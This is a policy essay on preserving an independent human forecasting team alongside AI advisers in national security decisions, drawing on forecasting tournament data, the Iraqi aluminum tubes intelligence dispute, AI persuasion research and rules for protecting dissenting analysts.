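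Software that claims to detect AI-written text would help little, because an analyst can take an idea from a chatbot and write it up by hand. The private estimates from step 3 are more useful. If, over fifty questions, one member's figures follow the AI's far more closely than the others' do, the head of the team has a reason to ask why, though the member may simply reason in a similar way. A member who has learned the AI's answer, perhaps in a corridor conversation, should be able to say so and sit out that question without penalty.

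### Whether human forecasters have already absorbed the models' errors

After measuring the correlation between models in a first study, Spiro looked for AI influence on people in a second. It covered 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November with its first after 1 February 2023, to see whether the community had moved towards the forecasts that three models gave later.

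The community's forecasts had moved slightly toward the models', with a correlation of 0.20. But news could have moved both in the same direction, since both tend to get closer to the truth as evidence arrives. Spiro therefore adjusted for how far each forecast would have moved toward the true outcome anyway. After this adjustment, the community moved about 0.2 percentage points toward the models for every 10 points between them. The 95% interval ran from −0.3 to 0.7, so the study detected no AI influence.

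If the true effect was as large as the estimate, a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting it, and Spiro calculates that about 500 questions would be needed. The dates are a bigger weakness. The second forecast came about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when probably few forecasters were using it routinely. The community forecast is also a median, which hardly moves if a minority copies a chatbot. In August 2026 de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reported that the best human forecasters were relying on AI for research and to add to their own reasoning. The result is reassuring about the winter of 2022–23 but is very weak evidence about an analyst hired today.

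### Whether human errors differ enough

Even people who have never used AI may make the same mistakes as models, because the models learned from what people wrote. Spiro's third study compared how far the Metaculus community and the three models overstated the chance of "yes" in five subject areas. The table shows the community's figures for questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch.

| Subject | Models' average overstatement | Community's, before ChatGPT | Questions |
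|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 24.9 points | 25.0 points | 16 |
| Society | 16.7 | 13.3 | 31 |
| Health | 12.1 | −1.6 | 34 |
| Economics | 7.9 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Geopolitics | 7.4 | 6.8 | 90 |

The correlation between the two columns of averages is 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases and did not introduce new ones. But there are only five subjects, so one can dominate the result. Without technology, which had just 16 questions, the correlation falls to about 0.55. For questions resolved after the launch, the correlation was −0.28, but there were only about 60 of these, and chance could easily produce a change of that size.

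The geopolitics row matters most to a cabinet and covers the most questions. People and models overstated the chance of "yes" on those questions by almost the same amount, so a human team probably won't correct a general tendency like this. Officials would have to find it in the records and adjust for it.

However, forecasters with the same average error can still make very different errors on single questions. One might overestimate technological progress by being too hopeful about self-driving cars, and another by being too hopeful about fusion power. Their averages would match, but each could correct the other's mistake. A team that guards against a missed invasion needs members whose errors differ in this way, which Spiro's third study did not measure. A ministry could measure this from the sealed answers once it had enough of them.

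### Whether people are still accurate enough

In Spiro's data, the community's average squared error was 0.084, about half the best model's 0.161. Those models are old, and specialized AI systems have since caught up with the best people.

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time, Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AI also took second place, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). While the contest was still under way, De Neufville compared such results to exhibition matches.

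Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, combining each side's forecasts into one. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they trailed by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

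The two sides tied, but their answers differed. Metaculus reported that in the spring round the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The professionals were therefore sometimes wrong by a lot when the bots were not. A government with both sets of forecasts could have investigated the questions on which they differed.

Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, but if de Neufville is right about top forecasters' habits, the professionals may have used AI themselves. Their tie with the bots is therefore less encouraging for a human team that isn't allowed to use AI. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so a team without it will have read less.

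Most analysts are also less accurate than these professionals. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts barely outperformed chance. Harford also gives scores from ForecastBench, a forecasting test on which 100 is perfect and answering 50% to everything earns 50:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record) | 68.9 |
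| Best specialized AI | 68.8 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 |
| General-purpose AI model without special tuning | just over 61 |

The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the statistical adjustment for this difference becomes less reliable with time.

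The standard a ministry's human team has to match therefore depends on which AI the ministry uses. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that the leading bots are usually commercial models with added software that takes them through a long research process. An official who pastes reports into an ordinary assistant is using something closer to the bottom row, which ordinary people roughly match. That may not last. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put general models only about six months behind the specialized ones.

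If the ministry does have the best AI, an ordinary person's typical error is about a fifth larger than the AI's (37.2 points short of perfect against 31.2). By the earlier formula, a plain average of the AI and an adviser that much worse is still more accurate than the AI alone if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.67. The adviser can also give a useful warning even when averaging doesn't help. A human team is therefore still worth having if it is modestly less accurate than the AI. It would not be if it were much less accurate and made the same mistakes as the AI, which is fair to expect of tired generalists working from an AI's summary.

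People may also keep an advantage on questions unlike those in the tournaments. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI. A cabinet constantly needs these forecasts, for instance on whether calling up reservists would make the brigades withdraw or attack sooner. People may not be good at them either, because a cabinet takes only one course and never learns what would have happened otherwise.

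Harford argues that making a forecast has value beyond the number, since it brings experts and decision-makers together to think in a structured way. An analyst who has spent three days on the field hospitals can answer a minister's follow-up questions and notice when the situation changes. De Neufville replies, in effect, that AI can give detailed explanations to far more people, because convening human forecasters is often too slow and expensive. Both can be right, but a minister who doubts the AI's forecast gains little from asking the same AI to explain it.

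### Staffing and training

Tetlock's results suggest choosing team members by their scores on past forecasts instead of by rank or reputation. A team also needs specialists who know the region, read its languages and understand military logistics, and they may not be the best forecasters. Including both good forecasters and specialists is probably better than looking for analysts who are both.

Team members have to keep practising without AI, because skills can fade quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors with thousands of examinations behind them at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced and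 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study was not a randomized trial, so other changes at the centres may account for part of the fall.

If analysts lose skills at anything like this rate, a ministry can't form an independent team by pulling ten people out of AI-assisted jobs on the day a crisis begins. It needs a standing team, or a rota on which analysts spend perhaps a year working unaided, with regular questions to answer and prompt feedback. Recruitment will also get harder, because junior analysts who have only corrected an AI's drafts will never have learned to write an assessment from raw reports. A ministry that waits ten years to set up a team may find nobody able to staff it.

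### Secrecy

The computers in the team's room need their AI functions switched off, including those built into search and word processing. The team's sealed judgement also has to be kept from the ministry's AI, and storing it on paper in a safe is adequate. If the judgement is on a network that the AI can search, the AI may find it and repeat it, and ministers will mistake the repetition for independent agreement. Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the bots for this reason.

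Giving the team access to raw intelligence is harder, because agencies often circulate summaries to protect their sources, and every extra person who reads the originals could leak them. But the team cannot do its job without originals, so the government has to accept that risk for a few cleared people or do without the team on its most secret questions. It could still show the team the original of any report on which the AI's answer depends heavily. Officials can identify these reports by removing them one at a time and seeing how much the answer changes.

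### How many questions a team can take

The Metaculus professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions in the 14-week spring tournament, or about one a day for ten people. Most of those questions asked for a probability, not a full assessment. Serious work is slower, and according to Alexander, hiring a team of superforecasters for a single problem used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

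At those rates, and allowing three weeks for a full assessment, a team of ten that split its working year equally between short questions and full assessments could answer about 110 short questions and complete seven or eight assessments. A government's departments may put that many questions to AI in a single morning. The team therefore cannot check routine advice, and nobody should suggest to parliament that it does.

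The long assessments should go to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as mobilizing reservists. Most of the short questions should be chosen at random from those departments already ask the AI, because only a fair sample can show how often the team and the AI are both wrong. At 110 questions a year, it would take more than three and a half years to reach the 400 needed for a tolerable margin of error.

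The team should also choose a few of the questions it studies, because officials who see nothing wrong with the AI's account of a military exercise have no reason to ask for a second opinion.

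## Getting a dissent to the decision-maker: the Iraqi aluminum tubes

An independent team's correct answer achieves little if ministers never see it, or see it in a form they can easily ignore. In 2001 experts at the US Energy Department worked out correctly why Iraq wanted a large order of aluminum tubes. INR, the State Department's small intelligence agency, agreed with their analysis and drew a wider conclusion. Both agencies objected in writing to the prevailing view, and a short version of their objections seems to have reached the president. The United States invaded Iraq anyway in March 2003, after its leaders cited the tubes as evidence that Saddam Hussein was trying to build a nuclear bomb.

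Two official inquiries reconstructed the dispute. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the fuller account of the agencies' papers. *Case Study: Iraq* (2005) is a chapter by a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. The commission also read the president's daily intelligence briefs, which the White House had refused to show the senators.

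### Rockets or centrifuges

In early 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminum alloy. UN resolutions banned Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, because they could be used in gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed inside a thin-walled tube, called a rotor, to concentrate the type of uranium that a bomb needs. One machine produces very little, so a plant needs thousands running continuously.

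On 10 April 2001 the CIA reported that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The agency gave no technical reasons, and one centrifuge specialist had done most of the analysis. The Energy Department, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, replied the next day. Its analysts agreed that the tubes could be made into centrifuge rotors but thought another use more likely. The tubes were only half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and Iraq was haggling with several suppliers, as it might over an ordinary military purchase.

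A month later the department identified the other use. Iraq had been making 81-millimetre rockets from tubes of this kind for years, and international inspectors had counted 66,737 such tubes in 1996. In June 2001 foreign authorities seized about 2,000 of the new tubes. The table compares the new tubes with Iraq's rocket tubes and with the two centrifuge designs that the CIA cited (measurements in millimetres).

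| | Tubes Iraq ordered | Iraq's rocket tubes, declared in 1996 | Beams centrifuge | Closest Zippe centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter | 81 | 81 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 | 74.4 | 69.85 | 74.2 |
| Wall | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.175 | 1 |
| Length | 900 | 900 | about 900 | 332 |
| Alloy | 7075-T6 | 7075-T6 | Duraluminum | 2000 series |

The tubes match the rockets in every row. Their inner diameter is close to that of the Zippe centrifuge, and their wall thickness and length are close to those of the older Beams centrifuge, but neither centrifuge matches in every row. According to the Energy Department, nobody had enriched uranium in a production plant with Beams machines, and Iraq had abandoned the design. The CIA nevertheless wrote in July 2001 that the dimensions "match" Zippe's. A later CIA chart gave the thickness of Zippe's walls as 2.8 mm and left out Iraq's rocket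 tubes. Energy Department analysts asked Gernot Zippe, who confirmed that his walls were no thicker than 1 mm. When they asked the CIA's specialist which design Iraq meant to build, he suggested that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that nobody could speculate.

Thick walls make a rotor heavy and hard to keep steady. The Energy Department calculated that Iraq would need at least 12,000 centrifuges with such rotors to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Only Russia and a European consortium had ever run more than 10,000 centrifuges. One of the department's analysts thought the plan was so impractical that, if Iraq really had it, "we should just give them the tubes".

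The CIA had a better argument about tolerances, the amounts by which each tube could differ from the dimensions ordered. Iraq wanted more precision than the National Ground Intelligence Center, the army's experts on conventional weapons, had seen in any rocket. The center therefore judged it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. But the center's analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rockets. Rocket engineers at the Defense Department later told the committee that the tubes were more precise than necessary but "perfectly usable", and that inexperienced designers often ask for too much precision. The tolerances were also two to five times looser than the Energy Department expected for a centrifuge rotor.

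The CIA had some reason for its suspicion. After the 1991 Gulf War, US agencies had discovered that Iraq was much closer to a bomb than they had thought, and they did not want to repeat that mistake. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that rockets best explained the purchase and found no evidence of a centrifuge programme. But it found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for its rockets just before the war, which made the demand for such high precision look odd. The commission criticised most agencies for treating a technical question, whose answer was "known or knowable", as a matter of Iraq's intentions.

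### Four agencies with one analysis

At a meeting on 25 September 2002, the CIA and three Defense Department agencies supported the centrifuge explanation, and the Energy Department and INR opposed it. The four-to-two majority was weaker evidence than it appeared. The Defense Intelligence Agency had found the CIA's presentation "very compelling" and had repeated its mistake about the thickness of Zippe's rotor walls. The other two Defense Department agencies specialized in intercepted communications and satellite images, neither of which could show whether a tube would make a good rotor. The army's rocket analyst had read none of the Energy Department's papers and knew of its view only from the two agencies that rejected it. The CIA had also given outside contractors a stack of its own material on 16 September and received a supportive paper the next day.

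This was a common-cause failure that involved no AI. The two dissents were not independent of each other either, since INR relied on the Energy Department for its engineering analysis. The number of agencies on each side was therefore a poor guide to who was right, yet the official judgement began with "Most agencies".

The CIA also tested the tubes without consulting the Energy Department. In January 2003 it reported that one had spun for two hours at 90,000 revolutions per minute, the speed a working centrifuge would need. A corrected report in May, after the invasion, said that only one of 31 tests had reached that speed without visibly damaging the tube, and that test had lasted 65 minutes. The CIA's specialist told the committee that his agency had worked alone because "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

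### What happened to the dissent in each document

From July 2001 to July 2002, the CIA wrote at least nine more papers about the tubes without adding any technical argument. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not read or answer them. The Energy Department set out its case in its own papers, including one of eight pages. INR published nothing on the tubes until 9 October 2002, after the Estimate was finished, although it had given the Estimate's staff a draft.

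The CIA told policymakers that agencies disagreed, but added that all of them thought the tubes *could* work in centrifuges. This was true, but it made the disagreement sound smaller than it was. In a September 2002 paper, the CIA said "some" in the intelligence agencies thought the tubes were for rockets, then cited the army's "national experts" against them. George Tenet, who ran the CIA and oversaw the other agencies, testified that he had not heard of the debate until that month, almost a year and a half after it began.

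By then the administration had told the public about the tubes. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* records Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, saying on CNN that they were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs".

**The National Intelligence Estimate, October 2002.** Senators had asked for the estimate only in September, so to save time the staff took the majority's case on the tubes from the CIA's latest paper. The main findings at the front described the tubes as part of the "compelling evidence" that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. The Energy Department's objection followed in one bracketed sentence that gave no reasons. INR argued in a full text box in the main findings that Iraq's known activities did not "add up to a compelling case". Both agencies explained their views at length later in the document. But a box presenting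 the army's case against rockets also mentioned the best evidence for them, the tubes Iraq had declared in 1996, as something that Iraqis had "claimed".

**The President's Summary** was a single page. The commission quotes INR's judgement in it that the evidence "indicates, at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". National Journal (2006) reported that the summary also mentioned both agencies' dissents on the tubes. According to National Journal, this was the first evidence that President Bush had known of the debate, but the White House refused to release the page. The summary covered every kind of Iraqi weapon, so it can have had little room for technical details such as the thickness of the tubes' walls. The commission found that the president's daily briefs were too short to convey doubt, and that a series of reports on one subject seemed to confirm each other even when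 they all came from one source.

The white paper that the government released to the public in October 2002 omitted the text boxes and the dissenting agencies' names. Readers learned only that some specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, so they could not tell that these specialists included the government's main experts on centrifuges.

In December 2002, Iraq gave the UN a long declaration about its weapons, and CIA analysts wrote a critique of it for the president. They called the critique "U.S. analysis" and complained that Iraq had not explained tubes "we believe suitable" for centrifuges, but they left out the dissents from INR and the Energy Department. An INR analyst protested by email that neither agency had seen the draft, although the CIA knew their views. A week after receiving the complaint, the CIA produced talking points that also omitted the dissents.

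Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN on 5 February 2003 that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while other experts, and the Iraqis themselves, said they were for rockets. He was more candid about the disagreement than Rice had been, but he grouped the dissenters with Saddam Hussein's government and did not mention that they included his own department's intelligence bureau. He also argued that the tubes were too precise for rockets, although the Defense Department's rocket engineers had told the CIA in January that they would work perfectly well in rockets.

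On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that its inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets. The inspectors had traced the tight tolerances to an Iraqi order to improve the rockets without redesigning them.

### What the dissenters got wrong

The Energy Department rejected the main evidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme but still accepted the conclusion. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, Saddam's meetings with nuclear scientists and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. The magnets were probably for missiles, and the Niger reports were based on forged documents.

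The commission called this position "flawed", and a former senior intelligence officer told it that the position had "made sense politically but not substantively". The Energy Department analyst who attended the Estimate meetings denied that anyone had applied political pressure, but admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not reviving its programme.

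This partial dissent may have done more harm than no dissent at all. A president who read that the nuclear experts doubted the tubes but still believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme could reasonably conclude that the case was strong enough without the tubes. It also left INR alone in dissenting on the most important question, whether Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

INR was closer to the truth than any other agency, but it too believed that Iraq was making "at least a limited effort" to acquire nuclear weapons-related capabilities. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had not tried to restore its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. INR entered no comparable dissent on biological or chemical weapons. The Estimate said with confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and that it probably had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. Searchers found no biological weapons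 stockpiles and no substantial chemical weapons stockpiles.

The judgement on biological weapons relied almost entirely on an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story. American officials had no direct access to him, but the Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports of what he had told a foreign intelligence service. INR runs no spies, so it had little evidence with which to challenge those reports. The Energy Department, by contrast, could measure the aluminum tubes and compare them with others.

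### Whether a better procedure would have changed the decision

If the leaders had already decided on war, putting the dissent on a more prominent page would have made no difference. Several facts suggest they had. Rice made her claim before the Estimate existed. If National Journal is right, Bush received the dissents and went ahead, and the inspectors' public report in March did not stop him either. The day before Powell's speech, a CIA manager replied by email to a colleague who doubted Curveball that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said", though he later told the committee that he had only been reading the newspapers. FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* quotes a news release in which Senator Jay Rockefeller accused the administration of repeatedly presenting intelligence "as fact when in reality it was unsubstantiated, contradicted,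 or even non-existent".

The commission blamed the agencies' poor work and found no evidence of political pressure on their analysts. But SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* notes that it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the agencies' intelligence, so its finding cannot show whether they would have listened to better intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) observed that the sudden change in the agencies' judgements in October 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The Energy Department analyst's admission raises the subtler possibility that analysts soften a dissent without being pressured, because they can see which way the decision is going.

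A better presentation probably would not have changed Bush's mind. The case for war also included chemical and biological weapons, and he had no comparable dissent to read on those. Clearer dissents would have been most useful to people who were still making up their minds. Powell was trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech, but nobody told him about the serious doubts over Curveball. When Congress voted in October 2002 to authorize the war, many members relied on what the administration had said in public. A rule for presenting disagreement should therefore cover what a government tells its parliament as well as what it tells its leader.

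### Rules for presenting a disagreement

The history of the tubes suggests five rules.

1. **The dissent appears on the same page as the judgement, in every version.** If officials shorten the paper for the president or rewrite it for the public, they shorten both views and omit neither. The agency that dissented approves the new wording, which would have given INR a chance to object to the "U.S. analysis" in December 2002.
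2. **Both views get the same length.** If the majority needs 150 words, the dissent may use 150. To prevent a crank from claiming half of every page, this right applies only to a dissent that meets the third rule.
3. **Each side names its evidence and says who produced it.** "Some analysts disagree" gives a reader nothing to check. "The Energy Department's centrifuge experts say that Iraq already makes rockets from identical tubes" does. The majority also has to say how many of its members did their own analysis.
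4. **Both sides write down what would settle the question.** A CIA officer suggested finding out the exact dimensions of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq was copying. In early September 2002 the agency refused, because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. A minister who had seen the suggestion could have ordered someone to do it.
5. **Somebody records a reply.** The majority answers the dissent's main piece of evidence, and the decision-maker writes a sentence or two on which view to act on and why. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story, so that evidence against their theory became evidence for it. A reply of that kind should count only if it also says what would prove the theory wrong.

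Congress wrote some related duties into law in 2004. The table applies the rules to what the agencies knew in September 2002.

| | CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Energy Department and INR |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | The tubes are for centrifuges | The tubes are for rockets |
| Best evidence | Inner diameter close to Zippe's; more precise than known rockets; secretive purchase | Same alloy and dimensions as the rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 |
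| Hardest fact to explain | Walls three times too thick for a Zippe rotor; no sign that Iraq was buying the thousands of other parts | Why rockets would need such precision |
| What would settle it | The Medusa's specifications; a test of the alloy in the tubes declared in 1996 | The same |

A busy president could read this in a minute. It would have shown that two fairly simple checks could make the answer much clearer, though it would not have proved the Energy Department right. Inspectors later did test the older tubes and found they were made of 7075-T6 aluminum, as Iraq had said. The US government learned of the result in February 2003.

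### A human dissent against an AI's answer

A minister who has to choose between a human team and an AI faces a problem that Bush did not, because the AI can argue much faster than the team. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much this difference in speed matters. In their main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

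The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

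The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (the difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups of people and versions of the AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Whether participants felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

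The experiments measured paid survey participants' opinions about policy, not ministers' beliefs about whether an army will attack. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their debaters were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, whereas a minister may have trusted an adviser for years. The researchers had told the AI to persuade, which a ministry would not normally do, although a minister who asks an AI "Why is the human team wrong?" comes close to giving it the same instruction.

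Suppose the AI again puts the chance of an attack at 10%, and the human team puts it at 70% because of the field hospitals. The minister reads both estimates and asks the AI about the hospitals. Within seconds it replies with 300 words about medical units in other armies' exercises, road accidents in training and the neighbour's new health regulations. Some of this may be true, but the head of the human team needs until the next morning to check it, and by then the minister has stopped worrying.

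The rule of equal length would therefore treat the team fairly and also recreate part of the condition in which the AI lost its advantage. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so nobody knows whether restricting length alone would be enough, and restricting both is safer. The minister would send questions to both sides through an official, who would return the answers together, each with the same word limit and no more than, say, five claims. Every claim would cite a document, and the official would check each claim before the minister reads it, because readers are bad at spotting false claims.

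These limits are a drawback when the AI is right and has more evidence. Each side should therefore be able to attach a longer annex. The minister should also see how accurate each side's past forecasts were, because two equally persuasive arguments may not be equally accurate. If three ministries' assistants all estimate 10% because they rely on the same record of past exercises, the page should show their estimates as one view with one source. Otherwise the minister will count them separately, as Bush's staff could count agencies.

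For the brigades, the page could list two questions that would settle the disagreement, whether the hospitals had appeared at any earlier exercise and whether they were now receiving blood. Blood spoils within weeks, and an army on exercise has little reason to send it. The minister, not the AI, should write the reply. It might read: "I am not calling up reservists today. The hospitals are still unexplained. I will call up reservists if blood arrives, and I want both estimates again on Friday."

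## Writing the requirement and testing whether it works

Nothing yet requires the minister to write that reply, or to keep the human team once its warnings become unwelcome. A written rule can require both. Officials will find the rule slow to follow and some leaders will dislike its results, so its drafters have to think mostly about how people would get around it.

### The main clauses

The rule should apply to specified kinds of decision, such as using force, mobilizing reservists, closing a border or declaring a state of emergency. If it applied only when a department had used AI, the department could avoid it by denying that it had, and outsiders could seldom check. The list of covered decisions also has to be short, because the ten-person team described earlier could complete only seven or eight full assessments a year. If forty decisions a year were covered, ministers would have to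 claim an emergency for most of them.

The drafters then have to decide who must be separate from whom. Members of the human team should not work for the department whose paper they check, and they should not see the AI's answer until an official has sealed their own. Each AI supplier should have to name the model its product runs on and report any change of model, because two products that run on different models in January may run on the same one by June. The government should also prevent any one contractor from choosing the documents for both models.

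A right to see original reports needs a deadline. An agency that withholds a report should have to explain why in writing, and the refusal should appear on the page that ministers read. Even official members of the intelligence system can struggle to get access. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Vance (2026), then the nominee to lead INR, blamed past problems on computer systems and agencies' restrictions on secret material, and wrote that INR had felt these problems acutely. Money from outside the departments the team checks should fund a fixed number of posts for about five years.

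The decision-maker should file a reply to a dissent before issuing the order or, if time is short, within 24 hours. Parliament could make an order invalid if the reply is missing, but officers would then have to wonder whether a mobilization was lawful because of missing paperwork. It is safer to have an auditor tell a parliamentary committee when replies are missing.

Ministers also need an emergency exception, because an army may attack before anyone finishes reading. To stop the exception from swallowing the rule, it should shorten the procedure instead of cancelling it:

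- The minister signs a reason at the time, and the reason has to be a deadline set by events, not by a press conference.
- The human team finishes its assessment anyway, within 24 hours.
- The decision lapses after three days unless ministers read the assessment and confirm it. This works for a mobilization but not for an air strike, where a late assessment can only inform the next decision.
- The auditor publishes how often ministers have used the exception.

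### Protecting analysts who disagree

In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, fired Mike Collins and Maria Langan-Riekhof, the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which manages National Intelligence Estimates. The firings came a week after the release of a council memo that found no coordination between Venezuela's government and the gang Tren de Aragua (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*). The Trump administration had cited such coordination to justify deporting Venezuelan immigrants. Gabbard's office said the two officials had opposed Trump, but it gave no examples. It described the firings as part of an effort to end the politicization of intelligence.

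The firings could make analysts cautious even if the memo was not the reason for them. The timing does not prove that it was, and new administrations often replace senior officials. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the firings, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on analysis that suited the president. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances have taught intelligence staff to stay silent. Gabbard also decided to move the council, and the staff who prepare the president's daily brief, from the CIA to her own office's buildings.

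*How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the State Department dismissed six INR analysts, five of them senior, in a general staff cut in July 2025. One was the only analyst covering US relations with Russia, and another had just become the only one covering Ukrainian politics. INR is too small to have two analysts on one subject or to move in extra staff during a crisis, as larger agencies can. Abramson, who resigned from INR soon afterwards, harshly criticizes the administration but does not claim that the department chose the six for their opinions. Whatever the reason, a president who needs a second opinion loses much the same, because a bureau with no specialist on Ukraine can hardly write a well-founded dissent about it.

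INR has had a new head, Vance, since August 2026. Vance told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June that he would regard protecting INR's independence as a core responsibility, and that policymakers should see "clearly delineated dissenting views". A month after he took over, Intelligence Online's *Nouveau changement au sein du renseignement diplomatique* (2026) reported that staff turnover was continuing. INR still has its role and a director who has promised to defend it, but it is unclear whether it has rebuilt the expertise it lost, and Vance's promise does not bind later directors.

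In June 2026 Bill Pulte became acting head of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Within days the office had fired six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026). A deputy director also lost their post (DiMolfetta, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, 2026). A source told CBS that the staff concerned had no tasks or outdated ones. That may be true, but a new director could say the same of a human team that spends quiet months practising for a crisis.

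A clause that restricted only firing would have covered six of those 51 people. The clause should also cover transfers, the abolition of posts and the withdrawal of clearances. In each case the government would give a parliamentary committee its reasons within a week, and an independent reviewer could order the government to restore the person or fill the post. Analysts would serve fixed terms of two or three years, so that a new government could eventually choose its own. The protection would make weak or partisan analysts harder to remove, which is a good reason to give it to a small team instead of a whole agency. American courts might reject limits on the president's power to remove officials. A duty to tell Congress about removals would be a weaker protection, but courts would be more likely to uphold it.

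Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq also recommended that the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which gives ministers an agreed assessment, be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", and therefore probably in their last post. An official who wants no further promotion has less reason to please ministers. But senior officials can still be dismissed, as Collins and Langan-Riekhof were, despite each having more than 25 years' experience.

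### What existing rules require

Congress responded to the failures over Iraq and the September 2001 attacks with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The act requires the Director of National Intelligence to assign someone to ensure that agencies carry out alternative or "red-team" analysis "as appropriate". It also requires someone who did not help write finished intelligence papers to review them and to survey staff every year about whether analysis is objective.

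ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives analysts more detailed duties. They must assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when an unlikely event would have serious consequences, and list signs that would change their judgement. They must also tell readers about significant differences between agencies. The table compares the clauses proposed here with the directive and the law's provisions on analysis.

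| Clause | 2004 law | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Alternative analysis "as appropriate" | All analytic papers, with allowance for purpose and deadline |
| Separation | Reviewers may not help write the papers they review | None between the authors of the main view and of the alternatives |
| Access and budget | No guarantee for a second team | Analysts should use all relevant information; no budget |
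| Protection | An official whom ODNI's analysts can consult about political pressure | The same official, also open to other agencies' analysts, with confidentiality |
| Reply to dissent | None | Readers learn of the difference but need not answer it |
| Emergency | No special procedure | Analysts adapt the standards to the time available |

A department in an advisory monoculture could meet the directive's standard on alternatives by asking its usual AI model for three other explanations of the brigades' movements. All the alternatives in the paper would then come from a single adviser.

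Two other standards in the directive could cause trouble for an independent team. Under the first, analysts should use all relevant information, so an official could insist that the team read the AI's summary before forming a view. The requirement therefore needs to treat an AI's answer as another opinion, which the team may see only after sealing its own. The second lets analysts express probability in words, and "unlikely" covers 20% to 45%. A cabinet that has decided to call up reservists at a probability of 25% could read "unlikely" and not know whether to call them up.

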